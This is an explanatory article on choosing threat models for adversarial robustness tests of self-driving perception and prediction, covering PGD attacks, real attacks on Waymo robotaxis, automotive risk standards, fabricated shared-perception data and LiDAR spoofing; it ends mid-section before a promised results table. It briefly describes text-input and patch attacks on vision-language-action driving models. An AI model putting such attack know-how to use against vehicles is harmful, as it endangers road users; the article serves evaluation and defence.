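# Choosing a Threat Model for Adversarial Robustness Tests of Self-Driving Perception and Prediction

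## What a threat model is and why a driving test needs one

An adversarial robustness test measures how badly a machine-learning system fails when someone picks its inputs to make it fail. In a self-driving vehicle, the system under test is usually a single module, such as the detector that finds other road users in camera images or in the point clouds of a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), or the predictor that estimates where those road users will be a few seconds later. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to force a wrong output from a model.

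A threat model is the evaluator's set of assumptions about the attacker: what he wants, what he can reach, how much he can change, who must not notice, what he knows about the model, and what outcome counts as success. A test result means little without one, because almost any camera detector fails if the attacker may tape over the lens, and almost none fails if he may only brighten one pixel by one step. Carlini and colleagues point out that a robustness claim without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, published success rates cannot be compared directly if they come from different threat models.

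In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently used gradients to compute adversarial examples, and deep networks for image recognition turned out to mislabel images after changes too faint for a person to see. Researchers disagreed for a while about whether this mattered for vehicles. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in self-driving systems, cites a 2017 paper which held that nobody needed to worry about adversarial examples in vehicle object detection. In 2018 two groups demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors, and stickers on a stop sign made a classifier misread it. The survey covers 53 papers up to the end of 2021, most of them on perception and none on prediction or planning.

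### One car through the driving system

In a modular driving system, a chain of separate programs handles a grey hatchback thirty metres ahead in the same lane. *Architecture 1.0*, from the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, gives the usual order as sensing, perception, planning and control, with each stage feeding the next. A map and a localisation module supply the vehicle's own position.

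The camera records the hatchback as a region of pixels, and the LiDAR records it as a cluster of points. The detector works frame by frame and outputs a box around the car, with a class ("car") and usually a confidence score. The tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one object with a speed and a heading. Tracking also compensates for missed detections. In Autoware, an interpolator uses the tracker's output to keep an object on the list when detection suddenly fails.

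Trajectory prediction comes next. It takes the recent positions of each tracked object and outputs a future path. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran predictors on nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. The predictors took four past positions as input and output twelve future positions, at two positions per second, so they had to forecast six seconds from two seconds of history. The planner uses the forecast to compute the vehicle's own trajectory, for instance slowing down because the hatchback seems about to brake. Control turns that trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands.

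An attacker can attack this chain at several points. A sticker on the hatchback's boot acts on the detector. Someone who drives the hatchback along a slightly odd path can mislead the predictor even if the detector and tracker work perfectly, because the predictor takes that path as input.

Shen and colleagues describe two gaps between attacking a module and attacking a vehicle. First, the model receives pixels or points, but a roadside attacker has stickers or a laser and must find a physical action that produces the right input. Second, a missed detection makes the vehicle do something wrong only if its effect persists through tracking, planning and control, and the effect of a miss at long range or for a few frames may not. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, stress the opposite possibility, that later stages amplify an error in perception.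 Because both can happen, a module's error rate is not enough to show whether an attack will change what the vehicle does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reproduced stop-sign attacks that often fooled the detector but never made the simulated vehicle run the sign.

Newer designs make these stages less distinct. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes four planned steps. First, a learned planner replaces the hand-coded one. Second, perception is also learned. Third, a single network maps sensor data to a trajectory, with no separate step for traffic lights or lanes. The fourth step keeps that network and adds separate perception modules for safety, and a "safety guardian" compares their output with the network's trajectory. Vision-language-action models are one form of the single network. They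 can take a command in words and output a written explanation along with the trajectory. The modular stack remains the default in Autoware 2.0, but software already exists to run NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action driving model, alongside it.

An evaluator of such a network may have no list of detected objects to score and may have a new input to consider. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes how one attack can corrupt the visual data, distort the model's account of the scene and lead to an unsafe action. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two Alpamayo models through their text input alone. Changes in the models' written reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the trajectory, so a garbled explanation is poor evidence that an attack has affected the driving.

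### The attacker's problem as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in a form that most later work shares. Let $x$ be a clean input, such as a camera frame with the hatchback in it, $y$ the right answer, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, and has to take it from an allowed set $S$:

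$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The evaluator wants the average of this worst case over the test data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

An ordinary accuracy test takes the average without the maximum. For image models, a common choice of $S$ caps the L-infinity norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single value, at $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at 120 can take any value from 112 to 128, and every other pixel can also change by up to 8.

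Nobody can usually compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so evaluators search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself climbs):

1. Start from a random change inside the allowed set.
2. Run the model on the changed input and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel it gives the direction, brighter or darker, that raises the loss.
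4. Move every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
5. If the result has left the allowed set, bring it back to the nearest point inside. For an L-infinity limit this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.
6. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then restart from other random points and keep the worst result.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the return to the allowed set, one round is

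$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. To see whether PGD misses much, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several small images of digits and everyday objects. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. This is encouraging but not proof, and driving scenes differ greatly from small images. A failure that PGD finds is real under the stated assumptions, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak.

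The same formula applies to trajectory prediction with little change. In Zhang and colleagues' work, $x$ is the recent path of another car, $\delta$ shifts its positions by up to a metre within limits on speed and acceleration, and $L$ measures how far the predicted path is from the true one. They also use PGD to search for $\delta$. The allowed set and the loss differ, and the evaluator chooses both.

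### The six parts

In this problem, the tester chooses the loss, the allowed set and the information that the search may use. Together, these choices are the threat model in mathematical form. They match the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the division that Carlini and colleagues use. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) likewise separates what an attacker knows from what they can alter, and observes that research often treats each item as simply present or absent.

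Three headings are too coarse for a driving test. "Capabilities" covers separate decisions about where the attacker has access, how much he can do there, and who might catch him. "Goals" combines what the attacker wants with what the evaluator will count. Dividing the threat model into six parts separates these decisions, and the test by Teymoorianfard and colleagues gives an example of each part.

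| Part | What the evaluator fixes | Place in the formula | Teymoorianfard and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The error or behaviour that the attacker wants | The loss $L$ | A change in the model's reasoning or trajectory |
| Access | The data, sensor signal or part of the road scene within reach | The parts of $x$ that $\delta$ can touch | Digital text input; no access to audio or visual sensors |
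| Perturbation budget | How much, where and in what way the attacker may change it | The size and shape of $S$ | Changed capitals, scrambled words and character noise that keep the meaning |
| Detectability constraint | The person or machine that must fail to notice in time | A further limit on $S$ | No observer named in the threat model |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows of the model and its defences | The information open to the search | The model's outputs, through queries |
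| Test of success | The measured outcome that counts | A threshold on the result of the search | For trajectories, added error above a set threshold |

An attacker's goal can be untargeted or targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack on a classifier $C$ needs only a wrong label, $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$, while a targeted attack needs a specific label chosen by the attacker, $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$. Getting the model to call the hatchback a bicycle is harder than getting it to call the hatchback anything other than a car. An attack on a predictor can likewise aim for any large error or for a specific one, such as an error to the left that would make the hatchback appear to be changing lanes.

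The test of success needs its own row because a search can only optimize a loss it can compute, and that loss is often a proxy for the attacker's goal. For example, an attacker who wants a collision may use PGD to lower the detector's confidence in a single frame. The evaluator still has to decide whether to count a lower confidence score, a missed box or an actual collision as success.

### Kinds of attacker knowledge

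The knowledge row has a settled vocabulary, which NIST sets out:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture, parameters and training data. He can compute gradients and run PGD directly.
- In a score-based black-box attack he can only send inputs to the model and read its confidence scores. He estimates from many queries which changes push the scores his way.
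- In a decision-based black-box attack he gets only the final answer, such as a label with no score. Typical methods start from an input that already fools the model and walk along the boundary where the answer flips.
- In a transfer attack he computes the adversarial example on a different model, the surrogate, to which he has white-box access, and then uses it on the target. Some versions never query the target at all.

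In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters. NIST reports that even with only black-box access, recent methods can evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. The distinction between scores and decisions fits classifiers better than trajectory predictors, because a predicted path is already a list of numbers. Anyone who can read the path can measure how far each attempt has moved it. The black-box attack by Zhang and colleagues uses these measurements to improve ten candidate changes round by round, without gradients.

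Changing the assumption about what the attacker knows can change a test result considerably. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on small colour photographs. Its accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

### One detector, two verdicts

An invented example shows how widely two honest reports can differ. An evaluator tests a camera detector on recorded approaches to a parked car, each 100 frames long, or about five seconds. The attacker wants the car to go undetected, can attach one printed poster to the car's boot, and has complete knowledge of the detector. The poster can be conspicuous. The detector never misses the car without a poster, but with the best poster the search finds, it misses the car in 5% of frames, at random.

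If success means at least one missed frame, the attack succeeds in $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, of approaches, and the evaluator reports a broken detector. The evaluator might instead require ten missed frames in a row, assuming that the tracker will fill any shorter gap. A run of ten can start at 91 places in the sequence, so the chance per approach is at most $91 \times 0.05^{10}$, which is less than one in 100 billion, and the evaluator reports a robust detector. The two reports use the same model, poster and footage and differ only in how they define success.

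Real misses are not independent. A poster that works at one distance and angle will probably work in the next frame too, which makes long runs of misses far more common than this arithmetic suggests. An evaluator who cares about runs has to count them in the footage, because they can't be calculated from the 5% figure alone.

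## Stating what the test is meant to show

The poster test produced two opposite verdicts because nobody had settled what it was for. Evaluators use adversarial tests to support two kinds of claim. A security claim is that a specified attacker cannot cause a specified harm. A worst-case claim is that no input in a specified set makes the system fail, even if nobody would ever produce that input. Carlini and colleagues accept both as reasons to study robustness and warn that the reason should shape the test. An evaluation of whether a mail filter stops real spammers should be very different from one that measures the worst case of a car's vision system.

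### Two claims about one stop sign

Suppose an evaluator tests how a vehicle handles a stop sign at a quiet junction. A security claim might be that a passer-by with an hour alone there and tools from a hardware shop cannot make the vehicle drive through without stopping. A worst-case claim might be that no arrangement of stickers covering up to a tenth of the sign makes the detector miss it in daylight at 10 to 40 metres.

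The evaluator, with full access to the detector, finds a sticker pattern that hides the sign. This refutes the worst-case claim. It does not refute the security claim, because the evaluator has not shown that the passer-by could have found the pattern or that the vehicle would have driven through. Then a colleague pulls a bin bag over the sign, and the vehicle drives through. This refutes the security claim but has no bearing on the worst-case claim, since a bag covers far more than a tenth of the sign.

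With $X$ for the chosen scenes, $S$ for the allowed changes and $f$ for the system under test, the worst-case claim is

$$\text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } \delta \in S:\ f(x+\delta) \text{ is not a failure}$$

If the test is meant to show only whether a failure exists, it needs an exact $X$, an exact $S$ and an exact definition of failure, but no assumption about anyone's motive or skill. The evaluator should therefore give the search every advantage, including white-box access. A detectability constraint matters only if the evaluator uses it to set the boundary of $S$.

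A security claim needs all six parts of the threat model, and each must fit a plausible attacker. An evaluator who assumes that a passer-by has an hour, for example, needs a reason for choosing that length of time. The harm must be something that happens on the road. The claim also covers everything the described attacker could do with the available means, including attacks the evaluator never tried, so a test of stickers alone can help refute the claim but cannot establish it.

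Positive evidence is weaker than refutation in both cases. Benchmark scores can hide this. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the usual robustness score is an average, so it guarantees nothing about any particular scene. For a search that finds no failure, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a check. The tester builds a copy of the defended model that is as close as possible to the original, plants an adversarial example in it, and runs the same attack. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure to find one in the original is weak evidence that none exists. There is no such check for whether a list of things a passer-by might do is complete.

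### Easier ways to defeat a stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues criticised the habit of citing security to justify research on small perturbations. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input from the test data and may change it by a small amount, measured in some Lp norm. They knew of no applied work that used these rules to secure a real system.

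"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" criticises the field's most popular example, the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction doesn't need to be subtle. He can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle sticker takes expertise and may fail on the detector in the actual car. Vehicle designers must deal with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind and some junctions that should have one never did. A detector that resists subtle changes but misreads more ordinary signs may therefore be worse overall.

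Their "test set attack" illustrates the same point more generally. The attacker changes nothing and waits for an input the model already gets wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the ordinary error rate, which made this attack easier.

Whether the bargain is a bad one depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a defence costs $a$ points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, and that a share $p$ of inputs come from an attacker. If every error costs the same, the defence pays when

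$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

A defence that lowers accuracy by 3 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 40 points on attacked ones reduces total errors only if attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which this threshold was 7.1% for one defended model. No road has close to that share of doctored signs. Such a defence may still be worthwhile, though, because some errors do more harm than others, and an attacker will pick the junction where a missed sign does the most damage.

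The argument that attackers have simpler options is also stronger for some goals than for others. Someone who wants to hide a sign can put a bag over it, and someone who wants to make a car stop needlessly can stand in front of it. There is no equally obvious way to use household items to hide a parked lorry from a camera and a LiDAR at once. An evaluator who makes a security claim should therefore write down the easiest known way to cause the same harm and compare the tested attack with it.

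### Reasons to search for the worst case anyway

None of this applies to a worst-case claim, and there are good reasons to make one. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the difference, and an evaluator would need about three billion for a 95% chance. A deliberate search for failures may find one in minutes. If a strong search finds none, that is good evidence that chance will not produce one either, at least for the kinds of change the test allows. A test limited to small shifts in pixel brightness provides very little evidence about how the system handles snow on a sign.

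Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote Gilmer and colleagues' paper, disagrees with his co-authors in one section of it. He argues that in security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. A bag over a road sign hides only that sign, but a printed pattern that defeats a fleet's detector works wherever somebody pastes it, and its inventor can post the file online for people who lack the expertise to design one. The fleet's operator, however, can retrain the detector once and send the fix to every car.

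People may also be less likely to notice an attack that fools only the machine. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where the attacker strictly needed a change that no human could distinguish, and found none. But they grant that a less noticeable attack gives the attacker deniability and may work for longer before anyone spots it. A sticker that only a detector misreads could stay up for weeks, whereas a bag over a sign also hides it from human drivers, one of whom will probably report it the same day.

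### What real attackers have done

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether anyone outside a laboratory uses the attack methods that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and abuses, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's deployed detector of phishing websites, which had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a few of the others and found decades-old evasion tricks.

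Research papers tend to measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues want the measure to include human time and skill as well. In a 2021 phishing-detector evasion contest they studied, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on domain expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues also want the threat model to describe the whole system around the machine-learning model, since real attackers seldom care about the model itself.

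The evidence has gaps. The phishing samples came from cases where the detector was uncertain, so they would not include a page that fooled it completely. An incident database can only contain attacks that somebody noticed. The researchers answer the question in their own title by saying that they cannot prove it yet. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion, still relies on their finding and adds no independent search.

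Most of the public record of attacks on driverless cars concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. People attacked its test vans in Arizona at least 21 times in 2018, according to police reports obtained by the New York Times and relayed in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018*. They threw rocks and slashed tyres, and one man waved a handgun. Another, Erik O'Polka, drove his Jeep head-on at a van until it stopped abruptly, and his wife said that he enjoyed braking hard in front of the vans. A test of a trajectory predictor against a hostile driver can start from O'Polka's behaviour, which did not require an optimised path.

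Later cases are even cruder. On 10 February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and threw a firework inside, and the car burned out, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Rozvášněný dav se vrhl na elektrický autonomní taxík. Auto zcela shořelo* (2024), which drew on Reuters. People also set Waymos on fire during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025. On 11 July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and tore out components, according to La Opinión's *Hombre vandaliza taxi autónomo de Waymo en Los Ángeles* (2026).

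Other people have used the car's safety behavior to hold it in place. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco spent about six minutes punching the windows of a Waymo with three passengers inside. The car stayed where it was while he stood close to it and drove off once he had stepped far enough away, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables the vehicle, because the software treats the cone as a construction hazard it may not pass (Cuthbertson, *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*). The same article describes a man in Denver who blocked Waymos with his Toyota, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them. Waymo attributes at least 30 incidents to him since its service opened there in September 2026, according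 to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The district attorney's office initially declined to charge him because it saw no damage.

The motives on record are mostly grievances. The man with the handgun cited the pedestrian an Uber test car had killed in Tempe that March, and the O'Polkas said a van had nearly hit their son. The San Francisco attacker shouted at the passengers for giving money to a robot. The Denver man's car belonged to a fleet that a company leases to Lyft drivers. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* infers a commercial grudge from this, but nobody has confirmed it. Police gave no motive for the East Hollywood attack. Carlini and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

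As for means, the cone cases matter most to an evaluator because perception made no mistake in them. The car correctly detected a cone and stopped. If the harm in a security claim is "someone strands the vehicle in traffic", an attacker can cause it even when the detector scores 100%, so testing the detector alone won't reveal the problem. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) argues that vehicles become easier to disrupt as they become more automated, even where causing a chosen misclassification remains hard.

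These cases prove that crude attackers exist, but they cannot rule out subtle ones, since a successful sticker attack might be recorded as an unexplained software error. An evaluator can fairly conclude that a security claim should cover the crude attacker first and that any claim about a subtle one needs its own argument.

### Rating the effort of an attack

The car industry has a standard way to make that argument. ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), which covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, includes a step for rating how feasible each attack is. itemis' *Attack Feasibility* explains that the rating measures how much effort an attack would take, not how probable it is. The reasoning is that attackers choose the path of least effort, whereas mechanical faults occur at random. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives the four grades: high feasibility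 for an attack that takes little effort, then medium, low and very low as the effort grows.

The standard allows three methods. The most detailed one scores five factors and adds up the points. An informative annex supplies example scales, which a company may adjust. The table applies these scales to two attacks. The first is the Denver method of placing cones around a robotaxi. In the second, the attacker extracts the production detector from a vehicle, uses it to compute a poster, and hangs the poster on a parked car so that the detector misses the car. The scores are illustrative judgements, and another analyst might set several of them a step higher or lower.

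| Factor | What the analyst judges | Example points | Cones around a robotaxi | Poster from an extracted detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 | Minutes: 0 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Specialist expertise | Skill and experience needed | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 | Layman: 0 | Experts in hardware and in machine learning: 8 |
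| Knowledge of the item | How closely the maker guards the information needed | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Access to the vehicle, and for how long | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 | A passing car has to stop: 1 | Hours alone with a vehicle's computer: 4 |
| Equipment | Tools needed | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke 9 | Cones: 0 | Tools for reading out hardware: 4 |
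| Total | | 0–13 high; 14–19 medium; 20–24 low; 25 or more very low | 1: high feasibility | 40: very low feasibility |

The poster's rating depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker first extracts the car's detector. The attacker could instead compute the poster on a public detector and hope that it also works on the car's. That would require up to a month (4 points), one expert (6), public information (0), easy access (1) and ordinary equipment (0). The total would fall from 40 to 11, and the rating would rise from very low to high. But the rating is valid only if the attack works, and a poster computed on another model may not. The analyst therefore needs the result of a transfer test before relying on the score of 11.

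The five factors omit the attacker's motive, the risk of arrest (which turned out to be small in Denver), and the number of vehicles one successful design would affect. Under the standard, the analyst rates impact separately, then combines it with feasibility to determine the risk. Stranding a taxi is easy and usually mild, while a collision with a parked car is hard to arrange and possibly fatal, so a very low feasibility rating doesn't justify dropping the poster from the analysis. The feasibility rating has no direct use for a worst-case claim, because that claim involves no attacker whose effort could be rated.

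### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, is the binding rule closest to a security claim. To get type approval in a country that applies the regulation, a manufacturer must run a certified cybersecurity management system. It must assess the risks to the vehicle type, including the threats listed in an annex, take proportionate countermeasures and test that they work. It must also monitor for attacks once the vehicles are on the road. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they comply. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation, so the regulation does not bind Waymo in the cities where people have attacked its cars.

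ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, comes closer to a worst-case claim. It covers AI in safety-related vehicle functions and addresses model output that is not good enough, whatever the reason. A developer who follows it must present a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification is voluntary and has no legal force of its own.

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. The Act affects cars indirectly, because it exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of its provisions and instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The March 2025 edition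 of NIST's taxonomy is a voluntary vocabulary for attacks and defences and requires no tests.

None of these four documents sets a perturbation budget or a pass mark for a camera detector. Developers can meet all four with a test whose threat model they chose themselves, so a reader learns little from a statement such as "tested for adversarial robustness under ISO/SAE 21434" unless the claim and the six parts accompany it.

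### Entry points below the diagram

Some practitioners think the problem starts earlier, with the list of attacks to be rated. Zhendong Ma, a senior staff engineer for cybersecurity at the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, objects in *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* that analysts usually work from architecture diagrams, while the weak points lie two or three levels further down, in the code. In his hypothetical example, the programs on a driving computer exchange messages through a network socket that never checks who is sending them, so any process on the machine could inject false messages into perception, planning or control. The official threat analysis would look complete because it covers every arrow between components in the diagram, but it would miss this flaw.

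Ma adds that safety mechanisms can themselves become entry points. Engineers design them for random faults, so an attacker who knows which fault triggers a controlled stop can produce that fault and stop the vehicle at will. The San Francisco activists did much the same with a cone. Ma recommends letting security engineers read the code and probe the running system before anyone finalises the threat model. He considers Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 a real improvement, but only a minimum.

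Ma's socket is hypothetical, and he doesn't say how many real vehicles have such a flaw, but the objection still matters for tests of perception. Marchiori and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to alter camera images directly must first control the vehicle's internal network, and they treat this as a serious obstacle. On a computer like the one Ma describes, one compromised program might be enough to alter the images. An evaluator who rules out digital attacks as unrealistic is therefore making a claim about the software around the detector, and that claim is credible only if someone has examined the software.

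## Choosing what the attacker can change: data, sensor signals or the road scene

The evaluator has to decide where the attacker intervenes before deciding how much the attacker may change. Two attackers may want the detector to miss the same parked car but have very different means of changing its input. An intruder in the driving computer can set any pixel that the detector receives, while someone with a printed poster can change pixels only indirectly, by altering the light that reaches the camera.

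A digital attack changes the data a model receives, such as pixels, points or recorded positions. A physical attack changes the scene or the signal reaching a sensor, so its effects pass through the real sensor. The table divides these into narrower access points, ordered from closest to the model to farthest out on the road.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | New version for every frame? | Precision | Duration |
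|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored or streamed data inside the vehicle | Control of a program or of the internal network | Yes, if the computation keeps up | Exact, down to one pixel or point | Until someone finds the intrusion |
| Messages from other vehicles | A vehicle with a valid identity on the shared channel | Yes, within a few hundredths of a second | Approximate, because the receiver blends in data from other vehicles | While the vehicles are in range |
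| Signal at the sensor: laser or electromagnetic interference | Equipment near the sensor or, for a laser, in its line of sight | Partly: the attacker can re-aim or switch the signal but seldom controls single values | From a chosen shape on one older LiDAR to coarse stripes across an image | Usually seconds, while the signal reaches the sensor |
| Signal at the sensor: cover or film | Contact with the vehicle | No | Fixed place in the image | Until someone inspects or cleans the sensor |
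| Objects and markings in the scene | A chance to place something on or near the road | No for print, yes for a screen | Exact on the object, but its size and place in the image vary with the view | Hours to weeks, for every vehicle that passes |
| Motion of another road user | A car, or a person on foot, near the target | Yes, at the pace of human steering | Limited by the driver's control and by errors in tracking | Seconds |

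The result depends heavily on whether the attacker can recompute the attack for every frame. An intruder with access to the car's computer can compute a separate attack for each of the hundred frames recorded as the car approaches, whereas a single poster has to work in all of them.

### Data inside the vehicle

An attacker who controls the data stream may not need an adversarial example. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes a replay attack, in which the attacker feeds the vehicle old LiDAR scans. In its example, a car ahead slows down from 110 km/h, but the replayed scans still show the scene before it slowed. The replayed points are genuine, so even a perfect detector would report the wrong distance to the car.

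A search over small changes to a point cloud will never find this failure. If the threat model gives the attacker control of the stream, the evaluator also has to test whether the software around the detector recognizes stale data.

### False data shared between vehicles

Some vehicles will use collaborative perception, sharing what they sense so that each can see around obstacles that block its view. A vehicle can send raw sensor data, a list of bounding boxes for detected objects, or a feature map, which is an array of numbers its network computes from the raw data. The receiver merges what it gets with its own data before it outputs any boxes.

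*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker who sends false feature maps. He owns one of the vehicles and has a valid identity on the network, so checking who sent a message doesn't stop him. He knows the shared perception model because his own car runs a copy, but he doesn't know the victim's tracker, predictor or planner. Vehicles exchange data 10 to 20 times a second, so he has less than 50 milliseconds to compute each false map, and he can't see what the other vehicles are sending in the same round.

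The attacker uses this access to shift the apparent position of a real car near the victim. In the "move-in" version, a car in the next lane appears to drift into the victim's lane, so the victim brakes unnecessarily. In the "move-out" version, a stopped car that partly blocks the victim's lane appears to be outside it.

In single frames from a simulated dataset, the researchers counted an attack as successful when the detected box and the attacker's desired box overlapped by more than half their combined area. The attack succeeded in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Some of those successes required little or no movement of the box, because the original box still overlaps the desired one when the shift is small. A weaker attack that hardly moved the boxes still succeeded in 9% to 15% of cases.

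The researchers ran the next test over three frames, capped each shift at half a metre, and followed the error through tracking and prediction. They called a case dangerous if the shifted car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of simulated scenarios, depending on the model and on what the attacker knew, but in only 7% to 11% of scenarios recorded from real vehicles.

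They also ran the attack as a closed-loop test in the CARLA driving simulator, so the victim's actions changed what it sensed next. The victim braked needlessly in 9 of 12 move-in cases and lost 11.7 km/h on average. It braked late in 4 of 10 move-out cases, where the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 47% to 91% for false braking and 17% to 69% for late braking. The victim and the attacker were also the only networked cars in the simulation, so no third car could send correct data to contradict the attacker's false data.

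This access point exists only where vehicles share perception data, so an evaluator of a vehicle that relies on its own sensors can leave it out and say why. The attack also requires a suitable car close to the victim, and the researchers tested it on academic models, not commercial systems.

### Lasers aimed at the LiDAR

In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker fires laser pulses into the sensor to corrupt the distances it measures. The attacker can use this to hide a real object from the vehicle (a hiding attack) or to make the vehicle detect one that isn't there (an appearing attack).

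Almost all earlier spoofing studies used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, which dates from 2016. They also assumed that the attacker could draw any shape in the point cloud, though none had shown this in practice. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) collected nine sensors and measured appearing attacks on seven for *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. They could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, and even there, points landed about 10 centimetres off within a frame and the shape moved by about 35 centimetres between frames.

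Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern, mainly to avoid interference from other LiDARs. Both features prevent an attacker from synchronising with the scan, which is necessary for placing individual points. They are less effective against cruder attacks. Firing pulses at random produced 28 false points on one newer sensor and more than 19,000 on another, and a hiding attack that needs no synchronisation still worked on some newer sensors. A test that lets the attacker place every point exactly therefore models a digital attacker, or a spoofer attacking an older sensor, such as one from 2016.

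Before 2025, LiDAR spoofing tests on moving vehicles had reached only 5 km/h, and no physical test had a range above 15 metres, so it was unclear whether the attacks would work at higher speeds and longer distances. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked from the roadside while a car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at up to 60 km/h. They began the attack at about 110 metres and tried to hide a pedestrian standing 2 metres outside the lane. The equipment cost about $2,300 for parts and roughly $11,000 for laboratory instruments and a laptop.

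They tested two newer sensors, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128, whose pulses carry a pattern. The table shows their results at 60 km/h, along with how often each detector missed the pedestrian when there was no attack.

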